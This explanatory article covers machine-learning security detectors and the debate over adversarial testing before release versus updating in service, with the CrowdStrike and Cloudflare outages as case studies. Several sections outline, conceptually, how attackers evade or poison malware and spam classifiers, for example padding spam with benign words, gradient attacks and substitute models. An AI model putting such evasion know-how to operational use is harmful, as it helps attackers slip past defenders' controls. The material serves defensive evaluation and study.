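# Adversarial testing and vulnerability disclosure for AI security systems

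## How AI detectors work and how they are made to miss attacks

An AI detector is a security product, or a component of one, that uses machine learning to classify files, messages, network traffic or behaviour as malicious or benign. Spam filters were an early example. Antivirus programs and intrusion detection systems, which monitor a network for signs of a break-in, now commonly contain one. Attackers can study a detector and modify an attack until the detector classifies it as benign and raises no alert.

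Vendors can look for such weaknesses themselves through *adversarial testing*, which measures a detector against inputs designed to defeat it. An ordinary test uses a fixed sample of known attacks. People who build, buy and regulate detectors disagree about whether a product should go on sale without adversarial testing, what vendors and researchers should disclose when they find a weakness, and how to weigh the intrusions a detector misses against the attacks it stops.

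### From file to verdict

A detector first turns its input into a list of numbers, the *features*. A model combines the features into a single score, often between 0 and 1, where a higher score means the input is more likely to be malicious. The product then compares the score with a threshold and issues a verdict. For Windows programs, *Adversarial EXEmples* (Demetrio, Coull and colleagues, 2020) describes a detector that reports malware when *f*(φ(*z*)) ≥ θ, where *z* is the program, φ extracts the features, *f* is the model and θ is the threshold.

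The features depend on the type of input. For an email, they may only record which words occur in it. For a network connection, they might include its duration and the volume of data sent in each direction. *EMBER2024*, a public dataset for malware research (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), describes each Windows program by 2,568 numbers, including the file's size, how often each byte value occurs, the operating system functions the program uses and the details of its signing certificate. The model learns from examples how to turn those numbers into a score. Developers supply a large set of files already labelled malicious or benign (about 2.6 million in this case), and a training procedure adjusts the model until its scores separate the two groups.

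Some newer detectors feed a file's raw bytes to a neural network instead of using hand-designed features, but the results so far do not favour this. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 Windows malware detectors trained on the same files, dating from 2017 or earlier, and ranked them on accuracy, durability, resistance to attack and speed. A model built on hand-designed features came first. On files from the original collection, that model and MalConv, a well-known raw-byte network, both scored 0.99 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that were correct. On files dated 2019 to 2022, the top-ranked model's score fell to 0.78 and MalConv's to 0.52. The later files also came from a different collection, so age alone may not explain the whole drop. Some decay is normal, though, because software changes, malware changes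 with it, and a model trained on old examples fits the new ones less well. Researchers call this *concept drift*.

All of these detectors are *static*, meaning they examine a file without running it. *Trident* (2026) describes the usual trade-off: attackers can manipulate static features more easily, but running every suspicious file in a safe, isolated environment takes time and a complex set-up.

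The older method is signature matching. A signature is a fixed pattern taken from a known attack, such as a characteristic run of bytes, and the scanner looks for it in each new file. Signatures seldom flag a harmless file, and an analyst can say exactly why one matched, but they work only on attacks that someone has seen before. Most commercial products mix methods. According to Joyce and colleagues, the roughly 70 antivirus products on VirusTotal, a service that runs many scanners on each uploaded file, use signatures for known threats. The products also use machine learning and hand-written rules of thumb to try to catch new malware and old malware that has changed enough to escape its signature. Vendors added machine learning partly because attackers had already learned to evade the earlier methods.

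### Two kinds of error

A *false positive* is a benign input that the detector flags, and a *false negative* is a malicious input that it passes. Adjusting the threshold to reduce one kind of error increases the other. For example, suppose a company's detector scans 10,000 files in a day, 100 of them malicious.

| Threshold | Malicious files caught | Malicious files missed | Benign files flagged |
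|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 96 | 4 | 198 |
| 0.7 | 90 | 10 | 99 |
| 0.9 | 70 | 30 | 10 |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 gives the company 188 fewer false alarms a day but lets in 26 more malicious files. No threshold eliminates both kinds of error, because some malicious files score lower than some benign ones. In the middle row, the detector flags only 1% of benign files, yet more than half of its alarms are false because there are 99 benign files for every malicious one.

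For this reason, researchers usually set the false positive rate, often at 1%, and then report how much malware the detector catches. At a 1% rate, the standard model that Joyce and colleagues trained caught 94.48% of the malware in their test set. They add that many real tasks need a false positive rate below 0.1%, which requires a stricter threshold and causes the detector to miss more malware.

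Whether missed attacks or false alarms matter more depends on what the detector is for. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) built a spam filter and set the penalty for discarding a legitimate message at 10, 100 and then 1,000 times the penalty for letting spam through. They tested it on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones. As the penalty rose, the filter missed 94, then 124, then 165 spam messages, and the number of legitimate messages it discarded fell from two to one. This trade-off is reasonable for spam, because an unwanted advertisement wastes only a few seconds of the reader's time. Missed ransomware can shut a hospital, although quarantining the hospital's booking software by mistake can also do a fair amount of damage.

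Vendors also hear about false alarms quickly, but about missed attacks late or never. People complain when a detector blocks a legitimate program they need, but when it passes an attack, its log shows the same entry as for thousands of harmless files. The victim has nothing to report until another control detects the intrusion or the damage becomes visible. This difference probably pushes thresholds towards missing more attacks. The worst outcome is an *undetected compromise*, either a successful intrusion that no control reports or a detector that has itself been corrupted without anyone noticing.

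Silent misses are hard to count, but Joyce and colleagues found a way to count some of them. Over 64 weeks they collected 6,315 files that no product on VirusTotal flagged at first but that several unrelated products flagged when scanned again at least 30 days later. These files' share of the dataset is not a miss rate, because the researchers filled the rest of it to fixed weekly quotas. The count also leaves out any malicious file that every product went on missing. The researchers labelled a file benign if no product flagged it on the later scan, so such a file could have entered the dataset as harmless software, and the next model would have trained on it.

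### Evasion and poisoning

*Evasion* means changing a malicious input so that it gets past the detector but still does harm. For example, a simple spam filter gives each word a weight based on how much more often it appears in spam than in legitimate mail, then adds up the weights. A message advertising pills scores high. If the sender adds enough words that are typical of legitimate mail, their negative weights bring the total below the threshold, and the filter lets the advertisement through.

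Evasion and concept drift both make a detector worse after release. Dalvi and colleagues point out that drift would happen whatever detector was in use, while an evading attacker responds to the detector itself. An *adaptive attacker* studies a particular detector and changes the attack to evade it. The usual measure of success is the *evasion rate*, the share of malicious inputs caught in their original form that the detector passes after they are modified.

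*Poisoning* happens earlier, when the attacker corrupts the data a detector learns from so that it later makes the mistakes the attacker wants. Spam filters that retrain on a user's own mail are vulnerable because anyone can send that user mail. For example, a firm bidding for a contract might send the customer messages that train the filter to treat a rival's bid as spam. NIST, the US standards institute, lists evasion and poisoning among the most widely studied and effective attacks on machine learning.

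Much of the research on evasion began with images. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (Demetrio, Biggio and Roli, 2022) reproduces a standard example in which a model identifies a photograph of a school bus with 94% confidence. After small changes to the pixels, the model reports an ostrich with 97% confidence, though a person still sees a bus. An attacker can slightly alter any pixel and still have a valid image, but one misplaced byte in a program will most likely stop it from running. Evading a detector is of no use to an attacker if the altered malware no longer works or the altered spam no longer sells the product.

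*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) sets out the requirements for a realistic attack. The attacker needs changes that software can actually make to the real object, and those changes must preserve what the object does. The result should look plausible to a human analyst, and it must survive any cleaning or conversion that the defender applies before the model runs. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) describes a further difficulty. An attacker may be able to work out which list of features would get past the detector, but there is no general way to turn that list back into a working program, and changing the program to alter one feature tends to alter others.

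In one respect, though, the malware author has it easier. A doctored photograph must still look right to a person, so the changes have to be small. Hardly anyone inspects the bytes of a program, and *MAB-Malware* (2020) notes that users are unlikely to notice any difference as long as the behaviour stays the same. The operating system also ignores parts of a Windows program that a detector may read, so an attacker can alter those parts without affecting how the program runs. The attacker has fewer kinds of change to choose from than with images, but can make much larger ones. Keeping the altered files working is the hardest part, so an evasion study that never checks whether they still run deserves less weight.

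### What the attacker knows

A test result means little unless the testers state what the attacker knew. NIST (2025) classifies attacks by the attacker's knowledge, goals and capabilities. In the *white-box* case, the attacker has full access to the model and can calculate which change to the input would lower the score fastest. In the *black-box* case, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs.

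The difficulty of evading a detector depends heavily on what it returns to the attacker. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2024) treats black-box attacks with and without access to scores as separate problems. An attacker who sees the score can keep each change that lowers it and drop the rest, but one who sees only the verdict may not know how close a failed attempt came. A product that shows users only "blocked" or "allowed" puts outsiders in this weaker position.

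Attackers can design an evasion without access to the detector's model. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017) describes an attacker who knows what kind of model the detector uses but has neither the model nor its training data. The attacker gathers similar data, trains a substitute, and designs the attack against that. If the attacker can query the real detector, its outputs can serve as training labels, which brings the substitute closer to the original. Attacks designed on one model often, but not always, work on another. Keeping a model secret therefore makes evasion harder but not impossible, and only testing can establish how much harder.

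### Early history

Researchers were training models to spot malicious programs from static features by 2001, according to *Trident*, and spam filters based on word statistics were already working well. Spammers responded by adding innocent words and breaking up suspicious ones with punctuation. Dalvi and colleagues modeled this contest as a formal game in 2004. When they let a simulated spammer with full knowledge of the filter add up to 20 words per message, the filter went from missing 94 of the 481 spam messages to missing all of them. A second filter, designed specifically for this attack, missed 93. This result depended on knowing the spammer's method and word limit, and when the researchers let the two sides keep responding to each other, the contest did not reach a stable outcome.

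In *Outside the Closed World*, Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson (2010) asked why machine learning was so little used in working intrusion detection systems despite its success elsewhere. They pointed to the serious consequences of errors, the great variety of normal network traffic and the difficulty of evaluating such systems soundly. They also argued that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to what it has seen than at detecting new kinds of attack, which was what people wanted it to do.

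At a 2013 conference, Biggio and colleagues presented a general method for attacking the classifiers then in common use. It uses the *gradient*, which measures how the classifier's score responds to a small change in each feature, to find changes that lower the score. They tested the method on detectors of malicious PDF files, allowing the attacker to add content but not remove any, and concluded that such detectors were easy to evade. They also argued that ordinary performance tests cannot measure the security of a learning system, so its designers should attack it themselves before anyone else does. Later researchers applied the approach to Windows malware, with evasion rates that vary widely by detector and attack.

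### Disclosure and layered defence

A *bypass* is a repeatable way past a detector. Outside researchers who find one customarily follow *coordinated disclosure*, in which they tell the vendor first, allow time for a fix, and then publish. Ordinary software flaws disclosed this way often receive a *CVE identifier* (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the standard public number that organisations use to track a vulnerability and check that they have patched it. A vulnerability here means conditions or behaviour of a product that let someone violate its security policy. Specialists dispute whether a bypass of an AI detector qualifies.

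*Defence in depth* means using several independent layers of protection, so that a single failure does not compromise the system. A company might combine an email filter, a malware detector on each laptop, limits on what each employee's account can reach, and backups that an intruder cannot delete. Independence matters because similar detectors can miss the same attacks. About 70 antivirus products failed to flag any of the 6,315 files that Joyce and colleagues collected when the files were first scanned, so a second detector of the same general kind may add less protection than its price suggests.

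## The case for adversarial testing before release

Supporters of adversarial testing before release want a vendor to attack its own detector, or pay someone else to, before customers depend on it. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of software vulnerabilities, gave the basic reason in a March 2020 note: machine learning tools built for security meet adversarial input "as part of their designed tasking". CERT/CC advised developers to test their models against known attacks, train them on adversarial examples and surround them with other defences. It added that training on adversarial examples makes a model much harder to attack but does not guarantee protection.

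CERT/CC calls on developers to act, while other advocates call on buyers or standards bodies. The case for testing before release rests on five arguments, each of which depends on an assumption that a critic could dispute.

### Hostile inputs and silent misses

Most machine learning products face attackers only occasionally, but a malware detector faces one every time it scans a malicious file, because somebody wrote that file and wants it to get through. Testing the detector on last year's malware does not show how much work an attacker would need to do to evade it. This argument for adversarial testing assumes that attackers adapt. If nearly all of them send the same unmodified malware to everyone, testing on past malware is close to the right test.

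Use in the field cannot replace a test, because missed attacks raise no alarm. *Machine Learning in Cybersecurity* (Spring, Fallon and colleagues, 2019), a guide for buyers from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute (SEI), compares the problem to a wartime study of aircraft armour. Engineers first considered adding armour where returning planes had bullet holes. But planes hit in other places had not come back, so the armour belonged where the returning planes had no holes. An organisation that judges a detector only by known intrusions makes the same mistake. In an adversarial test, the testers create the attacks, so they know how many there were.

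However, several products eventually flagged the 6,315 initially undetected files that Joyce and colleagues collected, so a vendor that watches its competitors' verdicts will learn of some of its own misses.

### One flaw, many customers

A vendor usually ships the same model to all its customers, so a bypass that works on one copy will probably work on the rest. Suppose 1,000 companies each run a different detector, and each detector has an independent 1% chance of failing badly in a given year. About ten will fail in a typical year, and very rarely more than 20. If all 1,000 run the same detector, the long-run average is still ten a year, but there might be 99 years with no failures and one in which every company fails. Anderson and Moore, in *Information Security Economics*, note that attacks often exploit a flaw in a program that many firms use, and that insurers find such correlated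 risks unattractive. Incident responders would presumably also struggle to help so many companies at once.

Once an attacker finds a way to bypass a security product, they can use it against everyone who has that product. In 2019, researchers published such a bypass for a detector made by the company Cylance. A week of testing by the vendor likewise protects every customer, which is a good reason for the vendor to do the testing rather than each buyer.

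The argument weakens if customers' copies differ, for example because each one retrains on local data. Identical copies are also easier to repair, since the vendor can fix them all with one update. The danger is greatest between an attacker's first use of a bypass and the vendor's discovery of it, and that period can be long because missed attacks may raise no alert.

### What buyers cannot see

Customers may not pay for testing even when it is worth the money. *Why Information Security is Hard* (Ross Anderson, 2001) explains why, using the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons". If 100 good used cars are worth $3,000 each, 100 bad ones are worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which, a buyer who thinks the odds are even will offer $2,000. The owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, buyers notice that only bad cars are on offer, and the price falls to $1,000.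 Anderson and Moore apply this to antivirus software: a customer who cannot tell good from bad might as well pay $10 as $20. A vendor that spends heavily on adversarial testing then cannot recover the cost through a higher price.

Schneier (2007), in *A Security Market for Lemons*, describes the Secustick, a storage device sold as secure. The technology site Tweakers.net examined it and found that the self-destruct feature did not exist, the password protection was easy to bypass and the data was not encrypted. The *Cybersecurity Technology Efficacy Research Report V1.0* (2020) still blamed information asymmetry for products that work less well than their vendors promise.

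There are two good objections to the comparison. A 2007 mailing-list post, *interesting paper on the economics of security*, points out that every used car is different, unlike security products. This seems right, but it strengthens the case for testing, because one credible test of a product can inform all its potential buyers. Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) objects that sellers may know no more than buyers, citing survey research in which nearly every company rated its security controls as equally effective, however many incidents it had suffered. Anderson and Moore accept that in some cases "even the vendor does not know" how secure its software is. Such a vendor cannot tell customers how secure the software is until somebody tests it.

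The lemons argument also supports disclosing test results, since buyers learn nothing from results the vendor keeps private. Outsiders cannot always provide this information themselves. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge*, tested four commercial antivirus products but called them AV1 to AV4 because the licence terms barred them from naming the products in a published comparison.

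Hiring an evaluator is not enough to ensure rigorous testing. Anderson describes how European governments, and later the international Common Criteria scheme, let vendors pay for the evaluation of their own products, which gave vendors a reason to look for the laboratory that asked the fewest questions. The authorities could in theory withdraw a laboratory's licence, but Anderson did not find the scheme satisfactory in any of the half-dozen or so disputed cases he worked on. His experience is with conventional products, but the incentive would be the same for AI detectors.

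Spring and colleagues propose seven questions to help buyers narrow the gap. Managers should ask themselves the first and last, which are what they want to find out and what alternatives exist. The other five are for the supplier and cover the data, the expected results, protection against attack, unintended effects and evaluation. To assess protection, the buyer should ask how the tool withstands well-documented classes of attack, "not an abstract question about all possible attacks", and how the organisation will notice an attack that gets through. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) similarly tells organisations to turn the supply-chain risks of AI into questions and requirements for vendors. A large bank can insist on answers, but a dental practice probably cannot and would struggle to judge any it received.

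### Dependence, and the argument against trust

People who install a detector may relax other precautions. They might cancel an older scanner, move an analyst to other work, or open attachments less carefully because the detector has already checked them. If the detector is easy to evade, the company could then be less safe than before the purchase. The law firm CMS warns that staff may not know when to intervene in an intelligent tool's decision, and that some tools give them no opportunity to do so. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is also concerned about overreliance on automated systems, according to Digital Watch's *UK cyber agency warns of growing vulnerability risks from Frontier AI*. These warnings don't measure how much people's behaviour changes, so this is the least well supported of the five arguments.

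Taddeo, McCutcheon and Floridi (2019) argue in *Trusting artificial intelligence in cybersecurity is a double-edged sword* that organisations should rely on AI for cybersecurity tasks but never trust it. They define trust as handing over a task with little or no control over how it is done, and reliance as handing it over while keeping some control, including the power to stop it. They argue that trust makes sense only when one can estimate how likely the other party is to behave as expected, which nobody can do for AI in cybersecurity. A system's good record does not predict how it will fare against a future attack, and it does not rule out a backdoor, a hidden trigger that an attacker has planted and not yet used.

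They want standards and certification to impose three requirements:

- Suppliers should develop models in-house and collect, check and store the training data themselves, because outside services give attackers a route to both.
- Suppliers should use adversarial training, in which one AI system attacks another to harden it and expose its weaknesses. Standards should also say how refined the attacks must be, since weak ones teach the model little.
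- Providers should monitor the system constantly after release, by running a clone of it in controlled conditions, putting the clone through regular simulated attacks and raising an alert when the deployed system's behaviour diverges from the clone's.

Only part of this is adversarial testing before release. Taddeo and colleagues doubt that much can be learned about robustness in use from tests during development, so they add the monitoring. The clone should reveal tampering with the deployed copy, but a disguised file that gets past one copy of a detector will also get past an identical one, and a backdoor planted before the cloning would be in both. Finding those weaknesses depends on how good the simulated attacks are.

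Their objection to certificates designed to win users' trust is also a warning for advocates of testing, because a pass mark could easily become such a certificate. A customer who sees a product labelled "adversarially tested" may drop other precautions sooner than one who sees no label.

### How a pre-release evaluation works

Fleshman and colleagues used a simple procedure. They scanned files they knew to be malicious or benign, modified them, scanned them again and treated the change in detection as the measure of robustness. A fuller evaluation before release would go roughly like this:

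1. The testers write down what the detector protects, what the attacker wants and what the attacker knows. Fleshman and colleagues assumed almost no knowledge, which they call the best case for the defender. The testers also fix the false positive rate, as in an ordinary test.
2. They run the detector on unmodified attacks and set aside those it already misses. They should test the whole product as customers use it. Fleshman and colleagues switched off the antivirus products' cloud features to keep their files confidential, so their results may not reflect full protection.
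3. They list the modifications they will allow, limited to those a real attacker could make. Some should be of kinds the developers did not train on. Otherwise, as Fleshman and colleagues caution, a good score may only mean that the model has learned those particular tricks.
4. They check that each modified attack still works, normally by running it in isolation. In one of their experiments Fleshman and colleagues overwrote small parts of each file, and they accept that this may have disarmed some of the malware.
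5. They set a budget of attempts, time and computing power. Fleshman and colleagues allowed up to ten changes per file in one experiment. CERT/CC reports that successful attacks on machine learning models have taken anywhere from seconds to weeks of ordinary computing, so a result without a budget is hard to interpret.
6. They adapt their attacks to the detector's defences. CERT/CC notes that some proposed defences fail once the attacker knows about them, and a test that leaves the testers ignorant would make those defences look sound.
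7. They report the evasion rate with its uncertainty and compare it with a release threshold that the vendor set before the test began.

Suppose testers start with 500 malicious files, and the detector catches 470. The testers then modify those 470, and 47 get through. The evasion rate is 10%, and the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 13%. If the vendor's limit is 12%, the detector passes on the estimate but fails on the upper end of the interval. The vendor must decide before the test which of the two counts, or it will be tempted to choose whichever lets the product ship. The interval also understates the uncertainty if many of the files are variants of the same malware, because the detector tends to catch or miss variants together.

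The right threshold for evasion rate depends on what other defences back up the detector. A 10% evasion rate might be tolerable for one email filter among several defences, but reckless for the only control on a machine that runs a water pump.

### Every product, or only where the stakes are high?

Taddeo and colleagues prefer a graded requirement to a universal one that would apply to any AI detector on sale. They want their three requirements met in full for national security and defence, and call them essential for critical infrastructure, but accept that they may cost too much for average commercial products. Small and medium-sized firms might adopt them in part, depending on their business and what they need to protect.

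Grading requirements by customer suits monitoring, which each customer needs separately. It suits pre-release testing less well, because the vendor tests a model once and then sells it to hospitals and bakeries alike. One bypass could also affect thousands of bakeries, so their combined risk matters even if the risk to each is small. However, a full evaluation by skilled attackers costs about the same for a product with 50 customers as for one with 50 million, so requiring one for every product could drive out small vendors.

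It seems more sensible to vary the depth of testing with how critical the system is. Every detector could face an automated set of known attacks, which is easy to repeat, while products sold for critical systems would also face human testers who adapt. Spring and colleagues similarly argue that every tool should have a risk assessment, which for machine learning should cover known classes of attack and the damage they could do. A draft NIST profile, open for comment until January 2026, also covers the use of AI for defence. According to Farmer and Abutouq in *Cyber AI Profiles*, it advises including evasion and poisoning in risk assessments. However, a risk assessment can be done on paper, so requiring one is a much weaker demand than requiring a test.

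### What a test cannot show

The obvious objection is that no test can prove a detector has no bypass. Advocates agree. Taddeo and colleagues call a full assessment of robustness "often a computationally intractable problem", because there are far too many possible inputs to try. Anderson gives a numerical argument about software in general. Suppose a product has a million bugs, and each takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one. A defender with 10 million hours a year will find thousands, but Anderson puts the chance that they include the attacker's bug at only 10%. (On his own figures it is nearer 1%, which strengthens his point.)

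The argument depends on the assumption that every bug is equally hard to find. Bypasses of a detector probably vary widely in difficulty, and testers and attackers will both tend to find the easy ones first. If a bypass takes an average of 1,000 hours to find, the same kind of calculation gives an attacker who spends 1,000 hours a 63% chance of finding it, and a vendor that spends 5,000 hours a 99% chance. For a bypass that takes a million hours, the chances fall to 0.1% and 0.5%. The vendor will miss nearly all the hard bypasses, and if there are enough of them, somebody will eventually find one. But it will catch most of the bypasses that an attacker with a modest budget could have used.

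Finding an easy bypass helps only if the vendor then fixes it, delays the release or tells customers to add another control. Spring and colleagues warn buyers against a tool that an attacker can defeat with a week's work but that takes three months to redevelop. A vendor can estimate both figures before release by measuring how long its testers take to find a bypass and how long its developers take to fix it.

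## The case for releasing first and updating in service

Repairs to a detector can take anywhere from minutes to months. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) reports that the company updates its spam rules every five minutes. People who favour early release argue that a vendor able to update this fast should put a useful detector into service after ordinary tests, watch how it performs and correct it as attackers respond. They accept that attackers will sometimes evade the detector, but argue that customers are still safer with it than they would be waiting for it.

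### Why not wait?

Customers without the new detector usually have an older one, which attackers can also evade. If attackers evade the old detector 60% of the time and the new one 20% of the time, holding back the new one because it exceeds a 10% evasion limit leaves customers worse off. This comparison works only if someone has measured both products, and it fails if the new detector misses attacks that the old one caught.

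Delay also costs customers protection for as long as it lasts, and concept drift continues in the meantime. *Towards a Fair Comparison and Realistic Evaluation Framework of Android Malware Detectors* (2022) took detectors trained on apps from 2012 to 2015 and ran them on apps from 2016 to 2019. Most of them made more errors of both kinds. A long evaluation before release therefore uses up some of a model's best months, and its result describes a version that the vendor will soon replace. (The gaps in that experiment were of one year or more, so it says less about a delay of a few weeks.)

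The best evidence for early release is that laboratory tests fail to reproduce some of the conditions detectors meet in service. *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (Kaya, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examined three published methods that judge a program by its behaviour. Developers usually train and test such detectors in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment for running suspicious files. There the methods caught about 95% of malware at a 1% false positive rate. On recordings from customers' computers, detectors trained in the sandbox caught about 17%. Training on those recordings raised this to about 49%. One reason for the gap is that some malware stops early when it detects a sandbox. The models therefore learned to treat a very short recording as a sign of malware, a pattern that does not hold on ordinary machines.

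Only vendors with products already in use can easily collect such recordings in bulk. But a vendor could collect them through its existing product and test the new detector on them before release. These figures also understate the share of all malware that a complete product would catch, because the malware in these recordings had got past the vendor's defences when it first appeared.

Advocates of early release also worry that vendors would design their products just to pass the test. If an examiner publishes 500 modified files, a vendor can train its detector until it catches all 500 and leave it just as easy to evade in other ways. The examiner could keep the files secret and change them every year, but results from different years would then be hard to compare. The worry is based on vendors' incentives, and it is unclear how many vendors would act on them.

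Finally, a detector seldom works alone, and its maker can update it after release. When researchers published a bypass of Cylance's detector in 2019, BlackBerry, which owned Cylance, responded by calling its models "living models" and listing the product's other protections. Neither BlackBerry nor Proofpoint argued against adversarial testing, but anyone who wants to release a detector without it has to rely on the same two points.

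### How a careful early release works

A cautious vendor can start by running the new detector alongside the old one and recording its verdicts without acting on them. Suppose that in one week the old detector alone flags 60 files and the new one alone flags 140. Analysts examine all 200 and find that 50 of the 60 files the new detector passed are malicious, so the vendor has found 50 misses before any customer depends on the new product. Analysts never see files that both detectors pass. Attackers also have no reason to adapt to a detector that doesn't yet block anything, so a good result at this stage is weak evidence of how it will perform once they do.

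Alert-only mode comes next, in which the detector warns staff but does not block activity. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes a product that can observe, detect or prevent activity depending on the customer's settings. A false alarm in alert-only mode wastes an analyst's time but does not shut down the booking software. An attack that the detector misses still raises no alert. Staff who follow up a genuine alert may find other parts of the same intrusion that the detector missed, but they have to do so before the damage is done.

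In a staged rollout, the vendor releases a product or update to successively larger groups of machines, called rings, and checks for problems before each expansion. According to Microsoft's *Use safe deployment practices to safeguard and manage your environment*, the first ring for its security software is the company's own staff, with millions of devices. Microsoft monitors performance, reliability and false positives in each ring. It does not mention monitoring missed attacks, presumably because they produce no signal. Microsoft also suggests that customers put their less valuable machines in the early rings. This is a sensible way to limit the damage from crashes, but an adaptive attacker probably cares more about the valuable machines, so the early rings may never face the attacks that matter most.

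Staging also slows repairs. CISA's *Safe Software Deployment* (2024), written by the US cybersecurity agency with the FBI and the Australian Cyber Security Centre, warns that attackers study security patches to find the flaws behind them, then attack anyone who has not installed the patch. An update that closes a bypass seems to carry the same risk for the customers who receive it last. CISA tells vendors to consider releasing urgent fixes at a different speed from routine ones, and says they may need an emergency stop.

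Rollback returns machines to the last version that worked. It limits the harm from a bad update, but somebody has to notice a problem before rolling back, so it doesn't help find attacks the system misses. It can also reopen a bypass that the update had closed.

Inspecting a random sample of passed items is the only one of these steps that can estimate the overall miss rate, but it takes a lot of analysts' time. Suppose a detector passes a million files a day, 100 of them malicious. Analysts who examine 1,000 at random have about a 10% chance of finding even one malicious file. For a 95% chance, they need to examine about 30,000, which takes 5,000 hours at ten minutes per file. They could concentrate on files that scored just below the threshold, but a well-made evasion may score far below it. The estimate will also be too low if analysts fail to recognise disguised attacks in the sample.

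Rechecking historical data takes fewer resources. Elastic (2025), a security company, describes using such data to identify threats it had failed to detect. Like the rescans by Joyce and colleagues, this method finds missed threats late, and only when new information becomes available.

Vendors can also pay outsiders to find bypasses. In January 2025 Elastic extended its reward scheme to the rules its products use to detect malicious behaviour on Windows. To qualify, a researcher had to run a program of their choice on a protected machine without triggering any alert and complete the attack within five minutes. Elastic excluded attacks that rely on delays, require administrator rights or exploit unpatched systems. These limits keep the number of reports manageable, but real intruders can wait as long as they like. Reward schemes can reveal bypasses but not how often attackers use them, and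 a lack of reports may only mean that the rewards were too small.

### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a routine update to Windows computers running Falcon, its security product. More than 8 million of them repeatedly crashed and restarted, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. The cause was a fault in the update, not an attacker evading the detector.

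CrowdStrike updates Falcon in two ways. Its AI models ship with full software releases. At the time of the faulty update, these releases already went to CrowdStrike's own staff first, then to early adopters, then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The faulty file came through a faster channel that carries rules for matching suspicious behaviour, which are separate from the AI models.

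CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a software release in February 2024 that introduced a new type of rule. The type's definition listed 21 input fields, but the software supplied only 20 values. CrowdStrike tested the new type by hand, with 12 fixed automated test cases, and in a stress test. It passed each time because field 21 in the test rules held a wildcard, which matches anything, so the software never needed the missing value. Four rules that CrowdStrike sent to customers in March and April worked for the same reason.

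One of the two new rules CrowdStrike released on 19 July needed a specific value in field 21. An automated validator approved it on the assumption that all 21 values would be present. When the software on customers' machines tried to read the 21st value, it read past the end of its list and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike had not tested the new rule in that software before release, the software had no check against reading past the end of the list, and the update did not go out in stages. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this did not fix the machines that had already crashed.

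CrowdStrike then added the missing checks, wrote tests that put a specific value in every field, and began testing each new rule individually. It now sends this content to a small group first and widens the release in rings, with a waiting period at each. Customers gained control over when and where they receive it. By the following July, they could set separate schedules for test machines and critical systems, or lock a machine to one version, according to CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025). Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) reports that the company has since required its partner security vendors to release updates gradually and monitor them.

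The outage is good evidence that a fast update channel can do a lot of damage before anyone can react. It also shows that a clean record may prove little, since four successful releases had never exercised the faulty part. It is weaker evidence about updates that cause security software to miss threats without any visible fault. CrowdStrike expects staged deployment to limit the impact of crashes, surges in false positives and performance problems. If the July update had instead made Falcon miss one family of malware, crash rates, false positives and performance would probably all have looked normal.

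A later failure at the internet company Cloudflare (2025) did involve machine learning. Cloudflare uses a model to score how likely each web request is to come from a bot, and it refreshed the model's list of features every few minutes because attackers change tactics quickly. On 18 November 2025 a database change filled the list with duplicates and pushed it over a size limit. Cloudflare's newer servers returned errors, which people noticed at once. Its older servers kept running but scored every request zero, meaning "bot", so customers who blocked bots turned away many real visitors. If the faulty score had meant "human", those servers would have let every bot through without an error message.

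Cloudflare's *Code Orange*, its 2026 account of the repairs, says that such changes now go out gradually and that servers keep the old list if they cannot read a new one. If the old list is missing too, they let traffic through without the bot check. This is reasonable for a shop that would rather serve a few bots than close, but it means that attacks go undetected when the detector fails.

### Do the layers fail separately?

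Suppose 1,000 malicious files arrive, the first detector misses 10% of them, and a second detector misses 5% when tested alone. If the two fail independently, the second misses 5 of the 100 files that reach it. But the first detector has already removed the easy cases. Kaya and colleagues estimate that sandbox-trained detectors catch about 60% of malicious files, down from 95%, when the test files resemble those that earlier layers leave unresolved. At that rate, about 40 files get through both layers instead of 5.

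Supporters of early release can reply that 40 is still much better than 100. They can also point to layers that do not classify files, such as backups and account limits, which are just as useful however well the malware is disguised. This is a good reply where such layers exist. It is weaker for a vendor whose "layers" are several models trained on similar data. Buyers cannot tell which kind of layers they have from separate scores for each one, so someone has to test the layers together. Kaya and colleagues recommend such tests but could not run them, because they had recordings of the programs' behaviour and lacked most of the program files.

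### Does an update fix the cause?

A vendor can block a known bypass within hours by adding a signature for the file that used it, but the attacker may then need only a slightly different file. Retraining the model goes further, and *Learning detectors of malicious web requests for intrusion detection in network traffic* (2017) describes a system that adds randomness to each retraining, so that the new version relies on different features and the known evasion stops working. This should help against an attack that exploits a quirk of one version, but it may not help if every version shares the weakness. BlackBerry's repair came closer to fixing the cause because it included removing the features most open to tampering.

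Updates can also make a system miss threats it used to catch. In *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025) studied detectors that learn from each new batch of apps with little or no access to earlier ones, because full retraining on billions of examples is impractical. After an update, the detectors missed up to 3–6% of the malware that the previous version had caught.

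Average accuracy can rise even when an update makes a detector miss malware it used to catch. If an update corrects the verdicts on 5% of files but newly misclassifies 3%, accuracy rises by two percentage points and the vendor reports an improvement, while attackers can reuse any malware among that 3%. Ghiani and colleagues added a training penalty for misclassifying files that the old version got right, which cut these reversals by up to half and in most cases kept detection competitive.

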